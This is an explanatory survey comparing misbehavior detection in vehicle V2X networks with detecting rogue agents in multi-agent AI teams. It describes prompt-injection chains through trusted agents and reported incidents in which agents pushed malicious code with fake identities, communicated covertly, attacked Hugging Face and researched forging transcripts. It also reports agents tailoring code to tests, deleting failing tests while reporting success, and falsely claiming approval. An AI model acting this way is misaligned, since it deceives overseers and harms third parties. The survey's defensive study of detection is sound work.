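# Detecting and isolating rogue agents in vehicle networks and multi-agent AI systems

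## How vehicles and AI agents cooperate, and how a trusted member goes wrong

Connected vehicles use short-range radio to report their position and speed. Engineers call this vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, because the messages also pass between vehicles and traffic lights, roadside units and sometimes pedestrians' phones. The messages let a car react to things its own cameras and radar cannot detect, such as a truck braking around a bend, but they also give other road users a new way to deceive it. If a vehicle with genuine credentials broadcasts a false position, the cars around it may brake or speed up in response. Researchers have worked for about two decades on detecting and excluding such vehicles.

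Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and exchanges messages with other agents. When several agents divide up a job, each relies on the others' work, and one bad member can spoil the result. Some of the vehicle methods look as if they would suit these teams, but no study appears to have tested this directly. Any comparison therefore has to rely on separate evidence from vehicle networks and AI systems.

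### What vehicles broadcast, and what a signature proves

The basic V2X message is the beacon, which a vehicle sends at short, regular intervals. It contains the vehicle's position, speed, heading, steering wheel angle and size. Vehicles also send warnings about events such as emergency braking or a traffic jam. Radio range is typically 100 to 500 meters, but under the European standards vehicles can relay a warning further.

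*A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues, 2022) cites a US government estimate that vehicle-to-vehicle messaging would prevent at least 439,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year. Deployment has been slow, though. In Europe, an industry and government partnership published the first harmonized communication profile only in September 2025, and EU-wide specifications are still being prepared, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

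An authority gives each vehicle a secret key and a certificate to keep strangers out. The vehicle signs every message with the key and attaches the certificate, so any receiver can check the signature immediately. A valid signature shows that an enrolled participant sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true.

An insider, meaning a participant with valid credentials, can send signed false messages in several ways. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) notes that an attacker may own a car or extract the keys from an old communication unit. Manufacturers can lock the keys inside a tamper-resistant chip, but the chip signs whatever the car's software sends it. Even if the software is sound, an attacker can feed it false sensor readings.

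In their example, an attacker broadcasts a warning about a traffic jam that does not exist. The signature is valid, so the vehicles that receive the warning accept it. Some take another route, which leaves the attacker with a clearer road. Others carry on, slow down near the supposed jam, and may cause a real one. Drivers who notice that there was never a jam have less reason to believe the next warning.

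False beacons can do more direct harm if a receiver treats them as fact. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated a stationary car that reported a speed of 46.19 meters per second, or about 166 km/h. The car behind acted on the report, accelerated from near standstill and hit the stationary car about two seconds later. The simulation disabled the following car's normal safe-speed check while that car was obeying V2X commands, so a real car with working radar might well have stopped.

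In another run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. An honest car accepted the report and began to move. It then broadcast its true new speed, and a second honest car set off in response. A check for false messages would find nothing suspicious about the first honest car or its broadcast, even though the attacker's false report had indirectly caused the second car to move.

### A team of AI agents

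*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as two or more separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same underlying model. Such systems can be large, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 1,000 agents worked together through a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

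Suppose a company asks a team of four AI agents to add a payment method to its online shop. A planner splits the request into tasks. A researcher reads the payment provider's documentation on the web and writes a summary. A coder edits the shop's software and runs commands to test it. A reviewer reads the changes and decides whether they go live.

These agents affect one another through several channels:

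- **Messages.** The coder works from the researcher's summary and may never see the original pages. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a research system built this way, in which subagents search in parallel and condense their findings for a lead agent.
- **Shared state.** Files, notes and databases outlast the conversation that produced them. In Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked in parallel on one codebase, so a mistake by any of them could end up in the material the others built on.
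- **Delegated authority.** The planner cannot run commands in the shop's systems, but it can get the coder to.
- **Joint decisions.** If the reviewer approves, or if several reviewers vote, the change goes live on the strength of their agreement.

Outside content can also bring an attack into the system. For example, one of the web pages may contain a hidden instruction to install a malicious software package. The researcher includes the instruction in its summary as a setup step, the planner turns it into a task, and the coder installs the package. At each handoff, the request looks normal and comes from a legitimate agent. Yang and colleagues describe a published attack that follows the same route, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send email.

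This is the insider problem again, and signing the messages would not have prevented it, because the researcher really did send the summary. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) similarly points out that establishing an agent's identity does not establish whether the person who started the task authorized a particular action. Unlike a vehicle's beacon, which is a set of numbers in fixed fields, an agent's message is free text, and the agent that receives it may treat any part of it as an instruction.

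The two settings are also starting to overlap. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) deals with language models inside V2X participants. Its threat model assumes that messages are authentic and focuses on misuse of the model through its prompts.

### Compromised, misaligned or faulty

A rogue agent, in the broad sense, is a member that works against the group's purpose. There are three ways this can come about.

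A *compromised* agent is serving an outsider. This usually happens through prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in the agent's input and the agent obeys it as an instruction. The researcher agent in the payment example is compromised, although its model is sound and would behave normally without the planted text.

If the agent is *misaligned*, the model itself pursues a goal or uses a method that the people who deployed it did not want, without any outsider involved. Restarting the agent is unlikely to help much, and other agents running on the same model may have the same tendency.

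A *faulty* agent makes mistakes without any harmful aim, such as misreading a test log or inventing a source. These mistakes are easier to catch in principle because the agent isn't trying to evade a detector, but agents that share a model can make the same mistake together.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a nonprofit's list of security risks, uses the word "rogue" only for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and counts hijacked agents separately. The vehicle literature mostly distinguishes only between faulty and malicious senders. Van der Heijden and colleagues count both as misbehavior that a detector should catch, because a car with a broken position sensor misleads its neighbors whatever its owner intended.

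A real case shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026 when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of those actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

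AISI found no real-world harm as a result, and no agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters.

Nobody had hijacked these agents, so "misaligned" is the closest fit, but faults also played a part. In some runs, errors in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. These errors don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that the targets were real. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

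A team might also go wrong without any rogue member. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to bad outcomes for the group. A search for a rogue member would then find none or wrongly identify one.

### How the detection methods divide up

Van der Heijden and colleagues sort the vehicle methods into four types, based on whether a method evaluates the data or the sender, and whether it works from one sender's messages or needs several senders. The AI examples below are analogies and not part of their scheme.

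| Type | Judges | Draws on | Example on the road | Possible example in an AI team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Data | One sender | Could a car have moved this far between two beacons? | The coder says the tests pass. Do they pass when someone reruns them? |
| Consistency | Data | Several senders | Do other cars nearby also report a jam? | Do two researchers who worked separately report the same facts? |
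| Behavioral | Sender | One sender | Is this car sending far too many messages? | Is the researcher using tools it does not need? |
| Trust-based | Sender | Several senders | Do past reports and other cars' votes support this sender? | Has this agent's earlier work held up when others checked it? |

A check on a single sender works no matter how many attackers are nearby, but it misses lies that stay within the limits. If receivers reject any speed above 250 km/h, an attacker can report 240. Lowering the limit would catch more attackers, but also more honest drivers who are speeding.

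Comparing reports from several senders can expose a lie that is physically possible. This usually requires an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the participants whose reports are counted are honest. If several attackers surround a car and send the same false report, the comparison may reject the one truthful report. An attacker may not need accomplices if it can pose as many participants at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. The fake identities in the AISI case were an attempt to do much the same thing to a human.

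Judging senders depends on judging data, since a car earns a bad score when some other check finds its messages to be false. Many proposals therefore judge both. A sender's record is slow to reflect a change, such as when a reliable car's sensor breaks or a reliable agent reads a malicious web page.

### Why rare attackers are hard to catch

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. *Recall* is the share of misbehavior that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest messages or members that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

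Recall and the false positive rate can stay the same while precision collapses, because precision also depends on how common misbehavior is. If *q* is the share of senders that are attackers, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

Take a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and let it judge a million senders:

| Share of attackers | Attackers flagged | Honest senders flagged | Precision |
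|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285,000 | 7,000 | 98% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but in the last one about 99 of every 100 senders it flags are honest. Excluding every flagged sender would remove nearly 10,000 honest vehicles to stop 95 attackers.

This affects how to interpret test results, because tests tend to contain many attackers. In the simulations by Gaber and colleagues, 20% of the vehicles were attackers. That is reasonable for a study of what attacks do, since rare attacks would produce few events to examine, but precision measured on such a mix would be a poor guide to precision on an ordinary road. The same applies to AI agents. About 8% of AISI's runs contained unsanctioned actions, and at that rate the detector above would have a precision of 89%. AISI cannot yet say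 how likely such behavior is outside testing.

The effect of a false positive rate also depends on what the detector counts. A car that sends one beacon per second sends 3,600 an hour. If the 1% false positive rate applies to each message, an honest car will trigger about 36 false alarms an hour, so a system that punished a car for a single alarm would soon punish every car.

When one sender in 10,000 is an attacker, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower, to reach even 50% precision. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* gives 3% as a typical allowance for false alarms, which would mean a precision of about 0.3% in the same conditions.

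A second detector can raise precision a great deal. Suppose it has the same recall and false positive rate as the first and examines only the senders that the first one flagged. It flags about 90 of the 95 attackers and about 100 of the 9,999 honest senders, which raises precision from 1% to 47%. This works only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Tall buildings that throw off a car's satellite positioning could easily set off both.

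## Checking a vehicle's messages against physics

A receiving car can test a beacon against the physical limits on how vehicles move. It needs the beacon, earlier beacons from the same sender, and a few facts of its own, such as its position and radio range. The tests use simple arithmetic. According to *TR 103 460* (2020), a study by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, several of them go back at least to VEBAS, a 2008 proposal that combined the results of multiple checks.

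### Four checks

Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, tested four checks that rely only on information the receiving car already has.

In the *acceptance range* check, the receiver rejects a beacon if the sender's claimed position is farther away than a radio signal is expected to reach. With a limit of 500 meters, a car that claims to be 2 kilometers away fails, because its signal could hardly have arrived from there. The limit is an estimate, since buildings shorten the range and open ground extends it. The researchers tried limits from 100 to 800 meters.

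The *sudden appearance* check assumes that cars drive into radio range from far away. If the first beacon from an unknown sender places it very close (within 25, 100 or 200 meters, depending on the setting), the receiver treats the beacon as false. The check is meant to catch "ghost" vehicles, which exist only in an attacker's messages. But it can also flag an honest car that pulls out of a parking garage or has just changed its identifier, which V2X vehicles do regularly to prevent tracking.

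The *speed check* compares two claims by the same sender. The receiver takes the distance *d* between the positions in two successive beacons and divides it by the time *t* between them. It then compares the result with *v*, the speed that the later beacon states, and flags the beacon if

|*d*/*t* − *v*| > *T*,

where *T* is a threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 2.5 to 25 meters per second.

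The *minimum distance moved* check flags a sender whose position has barely changed. The tests used cutoffs from 1 to 25 meters. The check can expose a roadside transmitter posing as a moving car, but it also flags an honest car waiting at a red light.

### A lie that the speed check catches, and one that it misses

Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 meters per second (72 km/h), but two of its beacons, sent one second apart, give positions 45 meters apart. Those positions imply a speed of 45 meters per second, 25 more than the car reported. A speed check that allows a difference of up to 10 meters per second would flag the car.

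Suppose an attacker adds the same offset, (250 m, −150 m), to every position a car reports. The car is really at (0, 0) and a second later at (20, 0), but it reports (250, −150) and (270, −150). Both reported positions are off by about 290 meters, but they are still 20 meters apart, so the implied speed matches the 20 meters per second the car reports. The offset cancels out when the receiver subtracts one position from the other, so no threshold on the difference between implied and reported speed will catch the attack.

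Whether the acceptance range check catches this attacker depends on where the receiver is. With a 500-meter limit, a receiver 100 meters from the attacker calculates a distance of at most 390 meters and accepts the beacon. A receiver 400 meters away may calculate up to 690 meters and reject it, but if the offset points toward that receiver, the calculated distance may be as little as 110 meters, which is within the limit.

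An attacker that switches abruptly from true to shifted positions exposes itself once, when it seems to jump 290 meters in a second. It can avoid the jump by shifting its reported position gradually. If the check's threshold is 10 meters per second, the attacker can add 10 meters to the offset every second without failing the check, and reach the full offset in about 30 seconds. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an automotive industry association, warns that an attacker who knows which algorithm is in use may stay below its threshold.

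### What the VeReMi tests found

Researchers had mostly tested their detectors on private simulations, which made the results hard to compare. Van der Heijden and colleagues published a shared set of 225 simulations, each covering 100 seconds of traffic in a model of Luxembourg. They combined five attacks with three proportions of attackers (10%, 20% and 30%) and three levels of traffic, from about 35 vehicles to about 500, and ran each combination five times. Vehicles sent one beacon per second. All attackers in a run used the same attack and falsified only their positions.

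The researchers counted each received beacon as a separate decision, so a false beacon that reached 100 cars counted 100 times. The table summarizes how three of the checks performed.

| Attack | Reported position | Acceptance range | Speed check | Minimum distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | The same point every time | Catches it | Weak | Catches it |
| Constant offset | True position plus (250 m, −150 m) | Weak, and varies with the receiver's location | Fails | Fails |
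| Random position | Any point in the simulated area | Catches it | Catches it | Fails |
| Random offset | True position plus a new random shift of up to 300 m along each axis | Weak | Works well at low thresholds | Fails |
| Eventual stop | True at first, then frozen | Weak | Works well at low thresholds | Catches it, especially in dense traffic |

The sudden appearance check did not outperform the other checks in any scenario, and its precision was extremely low. However, none of the five attacks involved ghost vehicles, which the check is designed to detect.

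The acceptance range check tests a car's position and the speed check tests its movement, so they missed different attacks. The researchers concluded that the two complement each other and that future work should look for good ways to combine them. Even together, they would leave the constant offset largely undetected.

The minimum distance check failed most clearly against the constant offset. In dense traffic with 30% attackers, its precision was 0.3 at every threshold, no better than flagging beacons at random. A car that shifts all its positions by the same amount still appears to move exactly as far as it really does, so the check flags attackers and honest cars at the same rate. Recall *r* then equals the false positive rate *f*, and the precision formula given earlier reduces to *q*, the share of attackers. If one sender in 10,000 were an attacker, the check's precision would be 0.01%.

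### False alarms from ordinary driving

The speed check also flagged honest cars, for instance when they braked for traffic lights. The positions in two beacons give a car's average speed over the interval *t* between them, while the later beacon contains its speed at the end of that interval. If the car slows at a steady rate *a*, the two speeds differ by *at*/2.

When a car brakes hard, at 6 meters per second squared, and sends one beacon per second, the difference is 3 meters per second, enough to fail the strictest threshold in the tests. Losing one beacon doubles the interval and raises the difference to 6 meters per second. The check is therefore most likely to reject an honest car during emergency braking, when the cars behind most need its beacons.

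Sending ten beacons per second would cut the difference to 0.3 meters per second but would also make the check more sensitive to positioning errors. If the error in a car's position changes by one meter between two beacons a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is off by 10 meters per second.

The original tests did not cover this second problem. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the dataset, lists the lack of a sensor error model among the first version's limitations. The false alarms in the 2018 results therefore came from normal driving and radio conditions, and real sensors would probably have added more.

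Errors were also unevenly spread across the receiving vehicles. Van der Heijden and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. For *n* vehicles with error rates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a mean error rate of *μ*, the index is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*μ*).

If four receivers each wrongly flag 10% of honest beacons, *G* is 0. If three of them make no mistakes and the fourth wrongly flags 40%, the average is still 10%, but *G* is 0.75. The index doesn't measure a detector's overall accuracy, since *G* would also be 0 if all four receivers had error rates of 90%.

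In dense traffic, the minimum distance check's false alarms were very unevenly spread, as would happen if receivers near queues and traffic lights got most of them. The acceptance range check had a similar problem with missed attacks. When attackers all claimed to be at one fixed point, that position was within the acceptance range of nearby receivers, so the check did not flag it. An average error rate can hide places where a check is almost useless, but an uneven spread also suggests that a second check could catch errors in those places.

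Some researchers have tried to adapt the checks to local conditions. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks using Sequential Analysis* (2019) attributes high false alarm rates to detectors that ignore the fast-changing driving context, and builds its model of normal movement from the data neighboring vehicles are currently sending. In *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021), Tsukada, Arii and colleagues added observations from other cars' sensors. In their experiments, the share of valid beacons that receivers wrongly rejected fell by about 15 percentage points, while the detection rate held steady. Both approaches rely partly on data from other senders, which gives an attacker some influence over the result.

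### The checks that industry and standards bodies list

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a group of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, proposed a basic set of checks for European cars in *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021). The set includes versions of the acceptance range, sudden appearance and speed checks. It also includes other checks, such as whether a car moves in the direction it claims to be heading, sends beacons at a permitted rate, or claims to occupy the same space as another car. A receiver can also use a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting an object's movement from noisy measurements, and compare each new beacon with the prediction.

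For passenger cars, the consortium treats the following values as implausible:

- a speed above 70 meters per second (252 km/h)
- acceleration or braking above 12 meters per second squared
- a turning radius below 3.9 meters
- a rate of turn above 1.5 radians per second

Such limits catch only grossly false values. In the simulations by Gaber and colleagues, a stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 meters per second, which would easily pass the first limit. A speed check would flag the car as long as its reported position stayed the same.

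The consortium's experts thought hard thresholds made little sense for movement data, apart from timestamps. They wanted receivers to account for the margin of error that a European beacon can state for each measurement. An error-tolerant check gives a score between 0 (certainly implausible) and 1 (no sign of misbehavior) instead of a pass or fail, so a car that is slightly over a limit but reports a large margin of error can get an intermediate score. This should spare honest cars with poor satellite reception, but an attacker could exaggerate its own reported margin of error to gain leeway.

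The list of possible checks has grown as standards have developed. 5GAA counted 15 beacon checks in a draft European standard in 2022. The current version, ETSI's *TS 103 759* (2026), gives 36 examples and sorts checks into five classes:

| Class | The receiver compares the beacon with | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed limits | The speed is too high for that type of vehicle |
| 2 | Earlier beacons from the same sender | The change in position does not match the speed |
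| 3 | A map or other local knowledge | The position is inside a building |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | Radar puts the car somewhere else |
| 5 | Other senders' messages, or other types of message from the same sender | Two cars claim the same position |

The 36 examples include neither sudden appearance nor minimum distance moved. The third and fourth classes are the most useful against a constant offset. A shift of 290 meters will put many positions off the road, and a nearby car's radar may detect the vehicle away from the position given in its beacon. A shift of one lane would be much harder to catch, because the position would still be on the road and the difference could be an ordinary positioning error.

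ETSI also lists checks for warnings. For example, a receiver can flag a traffic jam warning if the supposed jam is more than 1 kilometer from the sender's last known position. For a stationary vehicle warning, the limit is 100 meters. A receiver can also watch what the sender does next, since a car that warns of bad weather should itself slow down. An attacker can get around these checks by falsifying its beacons to match the warning, but this makes the deception more complicated to maintain.

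### Newer tests

*CARdea*, a 2026 system by Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, checks whether a car's new position follows from its previous position and velocity, whether its speed matches the distance covered, and whether its acceleration matches the change in speed. Unclear cases go to a trained classifier. The team simulated 108 hours of traffic with more than 49,000 vehicles, 5% of them attackers. The physical checks took about 0.1 milliseconds on a small, cheap computer comparable to those in cars.

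The system judges beacons in groups, so one odd reading does not trigger an alarm. For the acceleration test, the false positive rate fell from about 9% with groups of three beacons to about 5.5% with groups of seven, and larger groups brought no further improvement. At that rate, a receiver that gets ten beacons a second from an honest car and judges them in groups of ten would wrongly flag the car about 200 times an hour. The classifier did better on the unclear cases, with an average false positive rate of 0.55% and recall of about 95% for four types of attack.

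The test that predicts a car's next position remained weak, as was known, at detecting false positions that stay constant or differ from the true position by a constant offset. If an attacker falsifies position, speed and acceleration so that all three agree, the physical checks may miss the attack. Pesé and colleagues suggest adding a check on signal strength, because a radio signal weakens with distance regardless of the position given in the message.

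*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes such a check. The receiver estimates the sender's distance from the signal and rejects the report if the claimed distance differs from the estimate by more than a set fraction of it. Suppose the fraction is 50% and the receiver estimates that a car is 100 meters away. A claim of 390 meters is off by 290 meters, more than the permitted 50, so the receiver rejects the constant offset. A false position at about the right distance but in another direction would pass.

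Radio noise makes these estimates unreliable. In the same work, the designers considered lowering a sender's trust score after each failed check, but they abandoned the idea because noise caused honest senders' scores to fall. Their final version drops the suspicious report and leaves the sender's score unchanged. It cannot check forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

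*VeReMi NextGen* is a harder test than its predecessors, with 15 attacks, city and highway traffic, sensor errors, and cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. Hermann and colleagues report that its attacks are harder to detect than those in an earlier extension of VeReMi. But it is still a simulation, and 20% of its vehicles are attackers. It also leaves out signal strength, which the original dataset included, so researchers cannot use it to test the most obvious remedy for the constant offset.

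There is much less evidence from real roads. In 2020 ETSI described the published methods as scientific investigations that lacked practical implementation and field trials, and warned that systems would inevitably accuse some honest vehicles. A year later, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium wrote that field tests of the more advanced detection software had started but had not yet produced enough results. *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (IRT SystemX, 2025) presents the French research institute's work with Renault Ampere and other companies, which includes plausibility and consistency checks. A demonstration like this shows that the technology can run in a car, but measuring its false alarm rate would require many hours of recorded driving by honest vehicles.

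### What the checks need, and their main strength

All these checks need a reliable model of how the sender can move. Cars suit them well because they have mass, stay mostly on roads and cannot turn on the spot. Even so, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium planned separate limits for motorcycles, trucks, buses and emergency vehicles. The checks also need structured messages. A receiver can compare speed with distance only because each has its own field and known unit, and every beacon has a timestamp.

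The main strength of physics checks, which they share with other checks on a single sender, is that they don't need an honest majority. An attacker gains no extra votes by posing as 100 cars, because the receiver tests each supposed car separately. It also can't get an honest car flagged by accusing it, because these checks use only local information, as van der Heijden and colleagues point out.

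## Checking an AI agent's messages and actions against rules and records

A receiver can check an AI agent's message against evidence outside the message. If a coder agent writes "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass", the receiver can, for example, run the tests or read a record of the commands that the coder ran. It can't test the claim against the laws of motion, as it could a vehicle's reported position and speed.

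Such a reference is firm if checking against it gives a definite answer and the agent cannot change the reference. Physics meets both conditions. The references used instead for AI agents meet them to different degrees, and the table ranks them from firmest to weakest.

| Reference | What goes in | What the check decides | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Does every step follow? | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
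| Test suite | Code | Does the code give the expected results on the chosen inputs? | Faults on other inputs, code tailored to the tests |
| Tool log | An agent's report and a record of its actions | Did the agent do what it reported? | Harmful actions that the agent reports accurately, forged records |
| Permission and data-flow rules | A proposed message or action | Does a rule forbid it? | Harm that no rule covers, false content in a permitted message |
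| Second model's opinion | A message and its context | Does it look acceptable? | Convincing falsehoods, errors that both models make |

### Proof checkers

Checking works best on mathematics written in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify step by step. In the 1,000-agent experiment by Martin and colleagues, one lead agent and 999 helpers had to prove 60 statements, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent wrote proofs in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), checked them with Lean, and submitted them to a shared repository, where a grader checked them again. The agents finished in 28.7 hours.

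This check rejects a false step no matter who wrote it or why. Like the physics checks on a beacon, it needs no honest majority. Even if 999 hostile agents vote to accept a false step, Lean still rejects it. Outsiders can also repeat the check. After Anthropic published an earlier proof of the theorem in September 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize it, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

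The earlier proof also shows how checking proofs one at a time could miss circular reasoning. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains, the agents split the theorem into 29,511 smaller ones, and their platform checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements the proof relied on were true. If one agent proved A from B and another proved B from A, both proofs would be valid, but neither statement would be established. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all the proofs and built them as a single project, which would have failed if any part had been circular or unproved.

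Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The team used another tool to confirm that the final statement matched a reference file.

A proof checker also doesn't cover what agents do besides writing proofs. In the same experiment, a rogue agent could have claimed tasks in the shared database and never done them, or left misleading notes there, without submitting a false proof. Martin and colleagues cut the agents off from the internet, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a separate monitor review every action. They argue that no single layer of defense is enough to contain a team of agents.

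### Test suites

Most software has no formal proof, but it usually has tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a compiler, which turns source code into something a processor can run. Their test was unusually demanding because the compiler had to build the core of the Linux operating system. The finished compiler is 100,000 lines long and can do this for three types of processor. The agents had not written Linux, so the test could not contain their own misunderstandings.

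Tests cover only a sample of what a program might do. If a fault affects a share *p* of possible inputs, the probability that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 tests, but less than a 0.01% chance in 10,000. If a deliberate backdoor is triggered only by one secret 64-bit number, a billion random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it. Tests therefore defend much better against a faulty coder than against a compromised one.

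An agent can also write code to suit the tests. In a short, tentative investigation, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model to speed up a program in a task whose scoring had known flaws. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured and tailored its optimizations to the test data. Testing on data that the agent has never had access to would counter the tailoring, but not the moving of work outside the measured part.

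### Records of what an agent did

An agent that can edit tests can delete one that fails. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark. The report looks fine on its own, but a record of the file changes shows the deletion.

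Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A receiver could catch a false claim like this by looking up the approval, without judging the code.

Other discrepancies are harder to notice. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the differences were large enough to matter. peralice skimmed the sessions an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's account was so plausible.

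The comparison works only if the agent cannot alter the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. They wrongly believed it would inspect their transcripts, so they researched how to forge, edit or delete transcripts and built working prototypes for faking tool calls.

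It is safer for the system that runs the tools to keep the log than for the agent to write it. The system's log is like a neighboring car's radar, which measures a car independently, while the agent's own summary is like a beacon, in which a car reports on itself. Even a perfect log only shows what happened. It can confirm that the coder installed a package, but not that installing it was a good idea. Some claims can't be checked against the log at all. A receiver can count converted tests, but no log entry corresponds to "the design is sound".

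### Permission and data-flow rules

A rule can stop an action before it happens, whether or not the agent is honest, but rules are hard to apply to free text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe tool use depends more on interfaces that make permissions and the meaning of each action explicit than on a model inferring the right behavior from language.

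*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with structured messages. Each agent may send only certain types of message, and each type has fixed fields, such as a patient's name and phone number. Before a message or tool call goes through, Maris checks its format and then tests it against formal rules. Maris can block the message or call, mask particular fields, or let it proceed with a warning.

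In their hospital example, one agent searches patient records and another sends text messages to the patients it finds. A rule masks names and phone numbers in messages to the other agents, which don't need them. Another rule requires the patient data to be recent. If an agent sends the texts at time *t*, measured in seconds, then

send(*t*) ⇒ a patient search took place between *t* − 3,600 and *t*.

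The rule looks back at earlier events, much as the speed check on a car uses the previous beacon.

The researchers tested leaks between agents with 20 tasks for the hospital team and 20 for a travel-booking team. Without Maris, private data reached a compromised hospital agent in 80% of tasks when the agent just recorded what it received, and in 75% when it also planted instructions requesting data. In the travel team, the figure was 100% in both cases. With Maris, no private data leaked and the teams completed every task, at an average delay of 4.9%.

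The absence of leaks in 20 tasks follows largely from the design of Maris, which removes the named fields before delivery. The same result would be weak evidence for a statistical detector, since it would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 14%. Leak rates were high without Maris because these teams broadcast every message to every agent by default.

Maris controls where data goes but doesn't check whether it is true. If the agent that searches the records supplies the wrong phone number, Maris will let it through because it has the right format and is going to a permitted recipient. Developers must also anticipate what to forbid. A language model drafted two of the rules ten times each. All 20 drafts caught the violations in the test, but one also blocked legitimate work because of missing quotation marks.

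Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, keep free text and have language models extract facts from it. Their system turns a written policy into a logical rule about yes-or-no facts. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

NOT (sensitive_info AND publish_content).

If an agent tries to publish a secret access key, both facts are true and the action breaks the rule. The system blocks the action and explains why, so the agent can remove the key and try again.

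QuadSentinel has four parts. A state tracker works out which facts are true, a policy verifier applies the rules, a threat watcher keeps a risk score for each agent, and a referee makes the decision. In the full version, a small model makes the first decision and a stronger one reviews any refusal. The system checks both tool calls and messages between agents, so it can stop a planted instruction before another agent receives it.

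The researchers tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts:

| Version | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.4% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| No threat watcher | 90.0% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| No second review of refusals | 74.6% | 100% | 34.1% |
| A different model (Qwen3) in all four parts, no second review | 84.8% | 88.6% | 15.9% |

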